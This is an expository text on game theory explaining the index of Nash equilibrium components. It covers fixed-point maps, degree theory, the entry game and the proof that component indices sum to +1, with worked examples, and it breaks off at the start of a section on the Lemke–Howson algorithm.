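# The index of Nash equilibrium components in finite games

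## Nash equilibria, their connected components and the entry game

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by switching alone. Many games have several equilibria and some have infinitely many, but the equilibria of a game with finitely many strategies always form a finite number of connected sets, called components. Each component has an integer index, and the indices of a game's components always add up to +1.

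The index is of interest because games usually have too many equilibria, and an economist who wants to predict play needs some ground for preferring one to another. A candidate rule is to keep only the components whose index is nonzero or, more strictly, only those whose index is positive. Applying the rule requires computing the index, which is trivial for some equilibria and hard for others. One also has to judge what the rule selects, since the index is a topological integer with no obvious bearing on what sensible players would do.

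### Games, best replies and equilibria

A *finite game* has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, and a payoff to every player for every combination of pure strategies. A table of these payoffs is the game's *normal form*. Here is a small example, a Battle of the Sexes game. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

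| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to end up on the diagonal, but player 1 prefers (L, ℓ) and player 2 prefers (R, r).

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as L with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4. This example is *completely mixed* because it gives every pure strategy a positive probability. A *profile* lists one mixed strategy for each player. A *best reply* is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff against the other players' strategies. If player 2 plays r with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from L and q from R. So L is the best reply when q is below 3/4, and R is the best reply when q is above it. At q = 3/4, L and R give the same expected payoff, so both are best replies, as is every mixture of them.

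A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Battle of the Sexes has three: (L, ℓ), (R, r), and a mixed one in which player 1 plays L with probability 3/4 and player 2 plays r with probability 3/4. The mixed equilibrium is poor for both players, giving each an expected payoff of only 3/4. An equilibrium is *strict* when each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others. The two pure equilibria are strict, but a mixed equilibrium never is, because a player who randomises must be indifferent among the strategies in the mixture.

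A *duplicate strategy* is a pure strategy that gives all players the same payoffs as some other strategy of the same player, pure or mixed, whatever the opponents do. Suppose player 1 has a third row, M, with payoffs (1.5, 0.5) against ℓ and (0.5, 1.5) against r. These are the expected payoffs from playing L and R with probability 1/2 each, so M is a duplicate. Two games are *equivalent* if they become identical after all duplicates are removed.

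Adding M gives player 1 no new possibilities, but it changes the set of equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 has to play L three quarters of the time. Player 1 can now do this without using M, by playing L and M half the time each, or by any mixture of these two plans. The single equilibrium point therefore becomes a line segment of equilibria.

That segment is an *equilibrium component*, a connected set of equilibria that is not part of any larger connected set. A component can be a single point, as each of the three equilibria was before the game included M. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1986 that every finite game has finitely many components. The number is finite because expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities, so the equilibria are the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and the solutions of such a system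 always form finitely many connected pieces. *Characterization of Hyperstability*, by Govindan and Wilson, builds on this result.

A statement about games is *generic* if it holds for all payoffs except a set of lower dimension, such as a line in a plane. A generic normal-form game has finitely many equilibria, so each is a component by itself. Outside the generic case, components can take almost any shape. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) quotes a theorem that the solution set of any system of real polynomial equations is isomorphic to the set of completely mixed equilibria of some three-player game.

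One might hope to set the exceptional games aside as freaks. Game trees make that impossible.

### The entry game

The *extensive form* of a game is a tree that records who moves when, what each player knows when moving, and the payoffs at each end point. Pahl and Pimienta (2024) analyse the entry game in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*. Player 1 moves first and chooses Out or In. Out ends the game with a payoff of 2 to each player. After In, the two players play the Battle of the Sexes above, moving simultaneously. (L, ℓ) gives payoffs of (3, 1), (R, r) gives (1, 3), and the other two combinations give both players 0.

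A pure strategy in a tree is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. Player 1 therefore has four: In-L, In-R, Out-L and Out-R. The last two differ only in what player 1 would have done after a move that player 1 does not make. They are duplicates, and merging them into a single strategy Out leaves this normal form:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
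| In-L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In-R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The *outcome* of a profile is the probability distribution it produces over the end points of the tree. If player 1 plays In-L and player 2 plays ℓ, the outcome puts probability 1 on the end point with payoffs (3, 1). If player 1 instead plays Out and In-L with probability 1/2 each, while player 2 still plays ℓ, the outcome puts probability 1/2 on the Out end point and 1/2 on the end point with payoffs (3, 1).

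In-R gives player 1 a payoff of at most 1, whereas Out always gives 2, so no equilibrium uses In-R. If player 1 plays In-L with positive probability in equilibrium, player 2 does strictly better with ℓ than with r, and against ℓ player 1 does strictly better with In-L than with Out. The only equilibrium in which player 1 enters with positive probability is therefore (In-L, ℓ), and it is strict.

In every other equilibrium player 1 plays Out. Player 2 gets 2 regardless and is content with any strategy at all. Player 1 is content with Out as long as In-L pays no more than 2. If q is again the probability of r, this means 3(1 − q) ≤ 2, or q ≥ 1/3. The entry game thus has exactly two components:

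- the single profile (In-L, ℓ);
- the segment of profiles in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays r with probability at least 1/3.

(In the table with four rows the segment becomes a rectangle, because player 1 can also divide the probability of Out between Out-L and Out-R in any proportion.)

If all the payoffs in the tree change slightly, independently of one another, the bound of 1/3 shifts slightly, but there is still a segment. When player 1 stays out, the players never reach player 2's choice between ℓ and r. Player 2's payoffs therefore don't restrict that choice, and player 1's incentives impose only an inequality, which an interval of probabilities can satisfy.

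The same fact appears in the table as a tie between the two cells in the Out row, which are equal because they represent the same end point. The tree has five end points and so ten payoffs, two for each, whereas a general table with three rows and two columns has twelve. Payoffs that are generic for the tree can therefore still produce a table in the exceptional set. If player 2 got 2.01 in one cell of the Out row and 2 in the other, there would be no segment, but no choice of payoffs at the five end points can produce that difference.

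For generic payoffs at the end points, a game tree has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, provided that players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they once knew or did. *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (Govindan and Wilson, 2001) treats this theorem, which goes back to David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982. Since the outcome varies continuously with the profile and takes only finitely many values at equilibria, all equilibria in a connected component have the same outcome. In the entry game, every profile in the segment leads to Out with certainty, so choosing between the two components means choosing between two predictions of what an observer would see.

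Subgame perfection, a standard test, does not settle which prediction is better. It requires play after In to be an equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes. This rules out most of the segment, but player 2 may still play r with probability 3/4 or 1, since both belong to equilibria of that smaller game. Staying out therefore passes the test, as does (In-L, ℓ). A different argument, called forward induction, favours entry. Player 1 could have had 2 by staying out and can never get more than 1 from In-R. When player 2 sees that player 1 has entered, player 2 can sensibly infer that player 1 means to play L, and the best reply to L is ℓ.

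### Counting crossings in one dimension

The equilibria of a game are the fixed points of certain continuous maps from profiles to profiles, that is, the profiles these maps leave unchanged. The index counts fixed points with signs. The space of profiles usually has many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show how the signs work.

Take a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself. Its fixed points are the places where its graph meets the diagonal, the line on which f(x) = x. Going from left to right, count +1 whenever the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 whenever it crosses from below to above. Consider

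f(x) = x − 5(x − 0.2)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.8).

The graph starts at height 0.4, above the diagonal. It drops below the diagonal at 0.2, rises above it at 0.5, drops below it again at 0.8, and ends at height 0.6. These crossings count as +1, −1 and +1, for a total of +1.

The slope of the graph gives the same signs. At 0.2 and 0.8 the slope is 0.1, flatter than the diagonal, and at 0.5 it is 1.45, steeper than the diagonal. A slope below 1 gives +1 and a slope above 1 gives −1, so the count at each of these three points is the sign of 1 − f′(x). In higher dimensions, a determinant replaces 1 − f′(x).

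The total must be +1. The graph of a function f from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal, since f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, since f(1) is at most 1. If it meets the diagonal at neither end, it starts above and ends below, so it crosses downward one more time than it crosses upward. If there is a fixed point at an end, we can extend the graph slightly beyond the interval as a horizontal line and count in the same way. The total for games is also +1, but this needs a separate proof.

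The Battle of the Sexes has the same pattern as this function. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) gives an index of +1 for each of the two strict equilibria and −1 for the mixed one, in a version with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3) on the diagonal of the table.

A graph can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. The function

f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.3)²(x − 0.8)

stays above the diagonal all the way to 0.8, except that it comes down to meet it at 0.3. The touching point is a perfectly good fixed point, but the graph is above the diagonal on both sides of it, and it counts 0. Raising or lowering the whole graph by 0.01 shows why 0 is the right number.

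| Graph | Fixed points (rounded), with their counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.30 (0), 0.80 (+1) | +1 |
| f raised by 0.01 | 0.82 (+1) | +1 |
| f lowered by 0.01 | 0.21 (+1), 0.41 (−1), 0.78 (+1) | +1 |

If the graph moves up, the touching point disappears, and if it moves down, the point splits into two crossings with opposite signs. Either way, the counts near 0.3 still add up to 0. A small nudge can shift the crossing at 0.8 but cannot remove it, because the graph still has to pass from above the diagonal to below it nearby.

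Von Schemde, in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*, considers a family of two-player games in which both players get 1 − t if they both choose their first strategy, t if they both choose their second, and 0 if they fail to match. For t between 0 and 1, there are two strict equilibria and a mixed one in which each player chooses the first strategy with probability t. As t rises towards 1, the mixed equilibrium moves towards the pure equilibrium on the first strategies, and at t = 1 they merge into an equilibrium with index 0. For t slightly above 1, this equilibrium disappears, because coordinating on the first strategy gives a negative payoff and either player would gain by switching.

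A component can also be a whole interval of fixed points, as when the graph runs along the diagonal from 0.4 to 0.6. Its count depends only on which side of the diagonal the graph is on just before 0.4 and just after 0.6. The count is +1 if the graph goes from above to below, −1 if it goes from below to above, and 0 if it returns to the side it came from. The Out segment of the entry game corresponds to this last case. Its index is 0 because the indices sum to +1 and the strict equilibrium (In-L, ℓ) has index +1.

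In one dimension, the diagonal has only two sides on which a graph can lie, so the index of a fixed point can only be +1, −1 or 0, as Pahl (2026) points out in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*. In higher dimensions, the index can be any integer, and von Schemde constructs two-player games with a component of any given index.

### Where the index came from

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that a generic finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, gave a new proof that follows paths of equilibria through a family of games with logarithmic payoffs. The number would be odd if equilibria had signs that cancelled in pairs with one left over, and in 1974 Lloyd Shapley defined such signs for two-player games. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium by tracing a path, and Shapley showed that equilibria at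 the two ends of such a path have opposite signs. (His signs were the reverse of those used today, which give strict equilibria +1.) Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games*, used the signs to show that if a generic game has 2α + 1 equilibria, at least α of them are mixed. The indices sum to +1, so α of the equilibria must have index −1, and these must be mixed because a pure equilibrium of a generic game is strict and has index +1. Ritzberger (1994), in *The Theory of Normal Form Games form the Differentiable Viewpoint*, extended the index from isolated equilibria to connected components, which made it applicable to game trees. It was still unclear whether the index depended on the map used to compute it. Wilson and Govindan (1997), in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*, proved that for two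 players every map whose roots are the equilibria gives the same index, which agrees with Shapley's.

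## How the index is defined and why the choice of map does not matter

Every suitable map gives a component the same index. Wilson and Govindan proved this for two-player games in 1997, and it holds for any number of players. The reason is a second integer, the degree, which comes from changing a game's payoffs and so does not depend on a choice of map. Defining the index still requires a map, and two are in common use.

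### Two maps whose fixed points are the equilibria

John Nash introduced the older map in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. Take a profile σ and a pure strategy s of some player. The player's gain from s is the amount by which s would pay more than the player's current mixed strategy, or 0 if it would not pay more. Nash's map replaces the probability σ(s) by

(σ(s) + gain from s) / (1 + sum of the player's gains).

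Profitable strategies become more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. At an equilibrium all gains are 0, so the map leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, suppose the map leaves a profile unchanged. Every player uses at least one pure strategy that pays no more than the player's average, so that strategy's gain is 0. If the player's denominator were above 1, the strategy's probability would shrink. So every denominator is 1, all gains are 0, and the profile is an equilibrium.

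Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced the other map in 1993. Let G(σ) be the list of payoffs that each pure strategy of each player would earn against the other players' strategies in σ. Add these payoffs to the probabilities, then move each player's result to the nearest point of that player's simplex, the set of mixed strategies. In symbols,

f(σ) = r(σ + G(σ)),

where r is the move to the nearest point. Finding that point is easy: subtract the same number from all of a player's coordinates and replace negative results by 0, choosing the number so that the total is 1.

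In the Battle of the Sexes, let p be the probability that player 1 plays L and q the probability that player 2 plays r, and start from p = q = 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is 1.5 from L and 0.5 from R, for an average of 1. Only L beats the average, by 0.5, so Nash's map raises the probability of L to (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5 = 2/3. The Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map adds the payoffs (1.5, 0.5) to the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), which gives (2, 1), and then takes the nearest mixed strategy, (1, 0). Both maps shift player 1 towards L, but by different amounts.

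A little geometry shows that the fixed points of the second map are the equilibria. A point r of the simplex is the nearest one to z exactly when

(τ − r) · (z − r) ≤ 0 for every mixed strategy τ,

that is, when no step within the simplex leads closer to z. Put r = σ and z = σ + G(σ), and the condition becomes (τ − σ) · G(σ) ≤ 0 for every τ. This just means that no mixed strategy τ pays more than σ does.

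Both are what Pahl calls *Nash maps*. A Nash map takes a game and a profile and returns a profile. It is continuous in both, and its fixed points for each game are exactly that game's equilibria. The index would not be well defined without continuity in the payoffs.

### The displacement and its sign

The *displacement* of a profile is

d(σ) = σ − f(σ),

which is 0 exactly at the equilibria. At a regular equilibrium the Jacobian matrix of d, the table of its partial derivatives, has a nonzero determinant, and the sign of that determinant is the index. In one dimension this is the sign of 1 − f′(x).

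For the Battle of the Sexes, the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map works out as

f(p, q) = (p + (3 − 4q)/2, q + (3 − 4p)/2),

with any value outside [0, 1] cut back to the nearer end. Near the mixed equilibrium p = q = 3/4 no cutting is necessary, so d(p, q) = (2q − 3/2, 2p − 3/2). The Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) and determinant −4, so the index is −1. Near (L, ℓ) both coordinates do need cutting, and f sends every nearby profile to (L, ℓ) itself. The displacement is then the profile minus a constant, its Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the index is +1.

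This calculation would not work with Nash's map, because gains have a kink at 0. At p = 3/4, the slope of the new p as a function of q jumps from −1/4 to −9/4 as q passes 3/4. Even with the smoother map, the calculation does not work when the component is a segment, because there is no isolated point at which to differentiate. Many equilibria also lie on the boundary, where differentiating is difficult because f is defined on one side only.

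The boundary is the easier problem. We extend f to points outside the set of profiles by first moving them to the nearest profile, which generalizes extending a graph by a horizontal line. For the rest, Pahl and Pimienta describe the usual procedure. We replace f with a smooth map so close to f that it has no fixed points on the edge of a small neighbourhood of the component, and we choose this map so that each of its fixed points inside has a nonzero determinant. We then add up the signs of these determinants. All sufficiently close smooth maps of this kind give the same sum, which is the index of the component.

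When profiles have two dimensions, one can also find the index without smoothing. It is the number of anticlockwise turns the arrow d(σ) makes as σ moves once anticlockwise around the component, close to it. Around the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, the displacement swaps the two coordinates and doubles them, so the arrow turns once clockwise, giving −1. Around (L, ℓ), in the extended space, the arrow points straight away from the equilibrium and turns once anticlockwise, giving +1. In higher dimensions, a small surface around the component replaces the path, and the index is the number of times the arrow wraps around the origin. Pahl makes this definition precise using homology.

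Some papers use f(σ) − σ instead of σ − f(σ), which is natural in the study of dynamics because it points in the direction of movement. This multiplies the determinant by −1 once for each dimension, so the index changes sign when the number of dimensions is odd. The number of dimensions is the total number of pure strategies minus the number of players. The Battle of the Sexes has 2 dimensions, so both conventions agree. The three-by-two entry game has 3, so the reversed convention would give the strict equilibrium an index of −1. Combining formulas from two papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

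The index is defined using σ − f(σ) because the reverse, f(σ) − σ, would violate the normalization axiom in every odd dimension. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) uses a theorem of Eraslan and McLennan that only one fixed-point index satisfies three axioms. Normalization requires a constant map to have index +1 on any region that contains its value. Additivity requires the index of a region to equal the sum of the indices of separate parts that contain all its fixed points. Continuity requires that the index not jump when the map changes slightly.

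### The degree, or counting the equilibria of nearby games

Economists usually have more reason to perturb payoffs than a fixed-point map, since nobody knows payoffs exactly. In the entry game, suppose player 2 gets a bonus of 0.01 for choosing r, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 then strictly prefers r when player 1 stays out, so (Out, r) becomes a strict equilibrium with index +1. The only other equilibrium nearby has index −1. In it, player 1 plays In-L with probability 0.01, which offsets the bonus and makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 plays r with probability 1/3, which makes player 1 indifferent. If the bonus is for ℓ instead, player 2 prefers ℓ unless player 1 plays In-R, which player 1 never does, so there is no equilibrium near the Out segment. In both games, the indices of the equilibria near the Out segment sum to 0.

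To define this count in general, let g be a list of bonuses, one for each pure strategy of each player, and let G ⊕ g be the game G with these bonuses added. The *equilibrium graph* is the set of all pairs (g, σ) in which σ is an equilibrium of G ⊕ g. It can fold back over itself, since one g may go with several equilibria. Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986 that one can nevertheless straighten it out completely. In the form that Govindan and Wilson use, their *structure theorem* states that

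θ(g, σ) = σ + G(σ) + g

is a homeomorphism from the graph to a Euclidean space with one coordinate for each pure strategy. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. The inverse sends a point z to

σ = r(z), g = z − r(z) − G(r(z)).

This works for the same reason that the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map does. If σ is an equilibrium of G ⊕ g, then z is σ plus its payoffs, and σ is the profile nearest to z. So z determines σ, and subtraction then gives g. Conversely, for any z, if σ is the profile nearest to z and g is chosen so that σ plus its payoffs equals z, then σ is an equilibrium of G ⊕ g by the same nearest-point condition.

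A small example makes the folds visible. Two players each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, and both receive a bonus g for choosing A. Consider only profiles in which both play A with the same probability x. (As Govindan and Wilson note, index theory also applies to the symmetric equilibria of a symmetric game on their own.) A pays x + g and B pays 1 − x, so the advantage of A is 2x − 1 + g. With one coordinate in place of two, θ becomes z = x + (2x − 1) + g, and its inverse is:

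| z | Probability x of A | Bonus g |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | z + 1 |
| from 0 to 1 | z | 1 − 2z |
| above 1 | 1 | z − 2 |

As z increases, g rises to 1, falls to −1, and then rises without bound. The original game has g = 0, which occurs at z = −1, 1/2 and 2. These points correspond to the equilibria x = 0, 1/2 and 1. The slopes of g there are 1, −2 and 1, so the counts are +1, −1 and +1. When g = 1, the equilibrium x = 0 is at the fold z = 0, where g changes from rising to falling. It counts as 0 there, and any larger bonus removes it.

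The *degree* of a component is this count in any number of dimensions. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) describes the standard tool, the Brouwer degree of a map over a target value. If the map is smooth and its Jacobian determinant is nonzero at every solution, this degree is the sum of the signs of those determinants. It stays the same when the map changes continuously, as long as no solution crosses the edge of the region. Here the map sends z to g, the target is g = 0, and the region is a small neighbourhood of the points z that correspond to the component. If the component is not a regular equilibrium, we replace the target 0 with a tiny generic g and add the signs at the nearby equilibria of G ⊕ g.

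The entry game's table has twelve payoffs but only five pure strategies, so most changes to the table are not bonuses. *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* (Pahl, 2022) shows that the degree is the same when all payoffs vary. The theorem of Kohlberg and Mertens splits any game into bonuses and a remainder, and their homeomorphism leaves the remainder unchanged, so near a given component one can hold the remainder fixed without affecting the count.

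### Why the degree equals the index

The formula for g in the inverse of θ is already a displacement. Write

g(z) = z − F(z), where F(z) = r(z) + G(r(z)).

The map F applies the two steps of the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map in the opposite order, moving to the nearest profile first and then adding the payoffs. By the commutativity property of the fixed-point index, reversing the order of two maps does not change the index of corresponding fixed points. So the degree of a component equals its index under the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map.

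In the matching game, for example, the map near x = 1/2 is f(x) = 3x − 1, so 1 − f′(x) = −2, which is also the slope of g at z = 1/2.

Govindan and Wilson (1998) proved that the index equals the degree for one particular map in *Equivalence and invariance of the index and degree of Nash equilibria*. Demichelis and Germano (2000), in *On the indices of zeros of Nash fields*, proved the equality for any number of players and essentially any dynamics on the space of strategies. Since the degree does not depend on a choice of map, neither does the index.

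This would be false for maps that suit only one game. In the matching game without a bonus, the function

f(x) = x + x(1 − x)(x − 1/2)²

has the right fixed points, 0, 1/2 and 1. But its graph lies above the diagonal everywhere else, so 0 and 1/2 count 0 and only 1 counts +1. What disqualifies the function is that it cannot belong to a Nash map. Suppose it did, and lower the bonus g gradually from 0 to −2. Throughout, x = 0 remains an equilibrium with no other equilibrium close to it, so its count cannot change. At g = −2 it is the only equilibrium left and must count +1. It must therefore have counted +1 at g = 0 too, and the function gives it 0. Raising the bonus to 2 shows in the same way that x = 1 counts +1, which leaves −1 for x = 1/2.

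Pahl's general proof, adapted from an unpublished one by Govindan and Wilson, also uses all games at once. Given two Nash maps, we surround the set of profiles with a slightly larger set. On the edge of the larger set, neither map's displacement can be 0, because both maps send every point back into the original set. The same is true of any weighted average of the two displacements, so on that edge we can gradually turn the first displacement into the second without passing through 0.

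The equilibrium graph lies in the set of all pairs of a game and a point of the larger set. In the coordinates of the structure theorem, the graph contains exactly one point for each z, namely r(z), and every other point can slide away from r(z) along a straight line until it reaches the outer edge. The gradual change that works on the edge therefore works everywhere off the graph, so the two displacements wrap around 0 equally often near any component. This argument would fail for a single game with two or more equilibria, since a point sliding away from one might run into another.

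### An index from best replies alone

The index can also be defined without Nash maps. The best-reply correspondence assigns to each profile the set of all profiles of best replies to it, so its fixed points are the equilibria by definition. It is not a function, because an indifferent player has many best replies. McLennan showed in 1989 that there are continuous functions whose graphs lie arbitrarily close to the graph of such a correspondence, and that any two of them, if close enough, can be continuously deformed into each other while staying close. The *best-reply index* of a component is its index under any function that is close enough.

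Govindan and Wilson prove that the index under the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map equals the usual index by multiplying all payoffs by a large number λ. This changes no equilibrium, so it leaves the index under the map unchanged, but it does change the map. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. The payoffs are 0.9 for L and 0.7 for R, and the map moves p only to 0.6. With λ = 10, the payoffs are 9 and 7, and the map moves p to 1, the best reply. For large λ, the map is therefore one of the functions that stay close to the best-reply correspondence.

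Changing the payoffs therefore has no effect on any index if all best replies stay the same. For example, adding 100 to player 1's payoffs in a single column does not change player 1's best replies, because player 1 does not choose the column.

### Rules for working with the index

People rarely compute an index from the definition. They mostly use four rules, which Pahl and Pimienta list among the properties they rely on.

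If a neighbourhood of a component has no equilibrium on its boundary, a slight change in the payoffs does not change the sum of the indices of the equilibria inside. Govindan and Wilson show how slight the change must be. At every profile on the boundary, some player can gain by deviating, and the largest such gain is at least some positive number δ. If every payoff changes by less than δ/2, that deviation remains profitable, so no equilibrium can cross the boundary. The equilibria inside can change in any way that preserves the sum. For example, the Out segment broke up into two equilibria under one bonus and vanished under another. A component with a nonzero index cannot vanish under such small changes.

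Adding or removing duplicate strategies does not change the index. Govindan and Wilson stated this in 1998, but their proof covered only duplicates of pure strategies. They later pointed this out and gave a simpler, complete proof. The argument starts with a function h that stays close to the best replies of the original game. A new function on the game with duplicates translates each profile into the equivalent original profile, applies h, and expresses the result using only the original strategies. This new function is close to the best replies of the larger game. Its fixed points correspond one to one to those of h, and by commutativity they have the same indices.

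Adding the duplicate M to the Battle of the Sexes turns the mixed equilibrium into a segment, and the rule gives the segment index −1 without further calculation. The rule also allows simplifications other than deleting pure strategies. In one of the game trees that Pahl analyses, player 2 has four pure strategies, and an equal mixture of two of them is equivalent to an equal mixture of the other two. Player 2's mixed strategies form a tetrahedron, and treating equivalent strategies as the same point flattens it into a parallelogram without changing the indices.

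Deleting or adding a pure strategy that is an inferior reply to every equilibrium in a component does not change the component's index. By continuity, the strategy is also an inferior reply to every profile close enough to the component, so best replies near the component never use it. The best-reply correspondence therefore maps a whole neighbourhood of the component into the game without that strategy, where the index is the same. For a regular equilibrium, one can also see this directly from the Jacobian of the displacement. Near the equilibrium, the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map gives the inferior strategy probability 0, so the displacement in that coordinate equals the strategy's current probability. The corresponding row of the Jacobian has a 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so removing that row and its column does not change the determinant.

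In the entry game, In-R is always worse than Out, so deleting it leaves the index of the Out segment at 0. The same argument does not apply to In-L, which gives the same payoff as Out at the endpoint of the segment where player 2 plays r with probability q = 1/3. In-L is an inferior reply to every other profile in the segment.

The rule fails because of that one profile. Without In-L, player 1 can choose only between Out and In-R and always stays out, while player 2 can do anything. The game now has a single component, in which q runs from 0 to 1, and its index must be +1 because the indices of all components sum to +1. Deleting In-L has therefore changed the index from 0 to +1. The argument for the rule fails at the end of the segment, because In-L is the best reply at nearby points where q is slightly below 1/3.

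**Independent games.** Suppose two games with different players are played side by side, and neither affects the other's payoffs. An equilibrium of the combined game consists of an equilibrium of each game, and its index is the product of their indices. For regular equilibria, this holds because the Jacobian splits into two blocks, one for each game, so its determinant is the product of the blocks' determinants.

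When two pairs of players each play a separate Battle of the Sexes, the combined game has nine equilibria. In four, both pairs play a strict equilibrium and the index is +1. In another four, only one pair does and the index is −1. In the last, both pairs play the mixed equilibrium and the index is (−1) × (−1) = +1. So an equilibrium can have the same index as a strict one even if every player randomises and does worse than at any strict equilibrium.

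## Why the indices of all components add up to +1

The nine equilibria of the two side-by-side games have indices that sum to 4 − 4 + 1 = +1, the same total as in a single Battle of the Sexes. The indices sum to +1 in every finite game. One can prove this by deforming a Nash map, by deforming payoffs or, for two players, by following paths from one equilibrium to another.

### Deforming a Nash map into a constant

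Let f be a Nash map for some game, and let τ be any one profile, such as the one in which all players choose uniformly at random. For t between 0 and 1, define

f_t(σ) = (1 − t) f(σ) + tτ.

The set of profiles is convex, so an average of two profiles is also a profile, and every f_t therefore sends profiles to profiles. At t = 0, f_t is the Nash map, and at t = 1 it sends every profile to τ.

As t rises, fixed points can move, merge or split without changing their total index. The total could change only if a fixed point crossed the boundary of the region where we compute it. To rule this out, we use a slightly larger set that surrounds the set of profiles, as in the proof that all Nash maps give the same index. Each f_t maps every point of the larger set to a profile, so no point on its boundary is ever fixed. The total is therefore the same at t = 0 as at t = 1, where the map is constant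 and the total is +1. By additivity, the total at t = 0 is the sum of the indices of the game's components, so these indices add up to +1.

The matching game of the previous section illustrates the deformation. For symmetric profiles, the Gül–Pearce–Stacchetti map is 3x − 1, cut off at 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, with counts +1, −1 and +1. Let τ be x = 1/4. As t rises, the fixed points that start at 1/2 and 1 move towards each other, meet at x = 2/3 when t = 4/9, and disappear. The one that starts at 0 moves right along x = t/4 and is the only fixed point left when it reaches 1/4 at t = 1.

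The deformation above relies on convexity. It fails on a circle, because the average of two points on a circle usually lies inside the circle rather than on it. The total can then differ from +1. For example, a quarter turn moves every point of the circle, so the total count is 0. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) extends the argument to well-behaved spaces that can shrink continuously to a point within themselves, which a circle cannot do. It also extends the argument from functions to correspondences, so the result applies directly to best replies.

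Because the indices add up to +1, every finite game has an equilibrium. A region without fixed points has index 0, since an empty set of fixed points splits into two empty sets, and by additivity its index must equal twice itself. A game without equilibria would therefore have a total of 0 instead of +1.

The only fact about games that the argument uses is that the equilibria are the fixed points of a continuous function. It also applies to the function x + x(1 − x)(x − 1/2)², which gives the matching game's equilibria the wrong counts of 0, 0 and +1. These counts still sum to +1, so a correct total does not show that the individual indices are correct.

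### Deforming the payoffs

The degree counts, with signs, the solutions of g(z) = 0, where g(z) = z − F(z) is the map from the structure theorem's coordinates back to the bonuses and F(z) = r(z) + G(r(z)). To find the total, shrink F gradually to nothing:

g_t(z) = z − (1 − t) F(z).

At t = 1 this is the identity map, which has the single solution z = 0 and a count of +1.

The list z can be any list of numbers, however large, and on an unbounded space a deformation can lose solutions. For example, the equation (1 − t)z − t = 0 on the number line has one solution, z = t/(1 − t), when t is at least 0 and less than 1. This solution counts +1. It starts at z = 0 when t = 0 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 1 the equation becomes −1 = 0, which has no solution, so the total drops from +1 to 0 without any cancellation.

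This cannot happen to g_t. F is bounded because r(z) is always a profile and the payoffs at profiles are bounded. Every solution satisfies z = (1 − t)F(z), so no solution is further from the origin than the largest value of F. In the matching game, F lies between −1 and 2, so all solutions do too, for every t.

Kohlberg and Mertens proved the corresponding fact for changes in all payoffs. In Pahl's description, adding a single point at infinity turns the space of payoffs into a sphere, and their deformation must extend continuously to that sphere, so points that start far out must stay far out. The deformation meets this condition because it leaves the non-bonus part of the payoffs unchanged and moves z by a bounded amount as long as that part is bounded.

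The same bound works if the target is a list of bonuses other than 0, so the total is +1 whatever the bonuses are. Large bonuses also show that the total must be +1. If each player gets a large enough bonus for one strategy, that strategy is best whatever the others do. The resulting game has a single equilibrium, which is strict and has index +1.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two equilibria cancel as player 1's bonus b for playing L grows. (L, ℓ) remains an equilibrium for every positive b. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 still plays L with probability 3/4, but player 2 has to play r with probability (3 + b)/4 to keep player 1 indifferent. At b = 1, this probability reaches 1. Player 1 is then indifferent between L and R against r, and r is a best reply as long as player 1 plays L with probability at most 3/4. This creates a segment of equilibria from (R, r) to the profile where player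 1 plays L with probability 3/4 and player 2 plays r. The segment joins the former pure and mixed equilibria, so its index is (+1) + (−1) = 0. For b above 1, the segment disappears and (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

For two-player games, one proof avoids topology by using the algorithm that Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published in 1964, which also finds an equilibrium. The game must be *nondegenerate*, meaning that no mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies has more than k pure best replies. Generic two-player games satisfy this.

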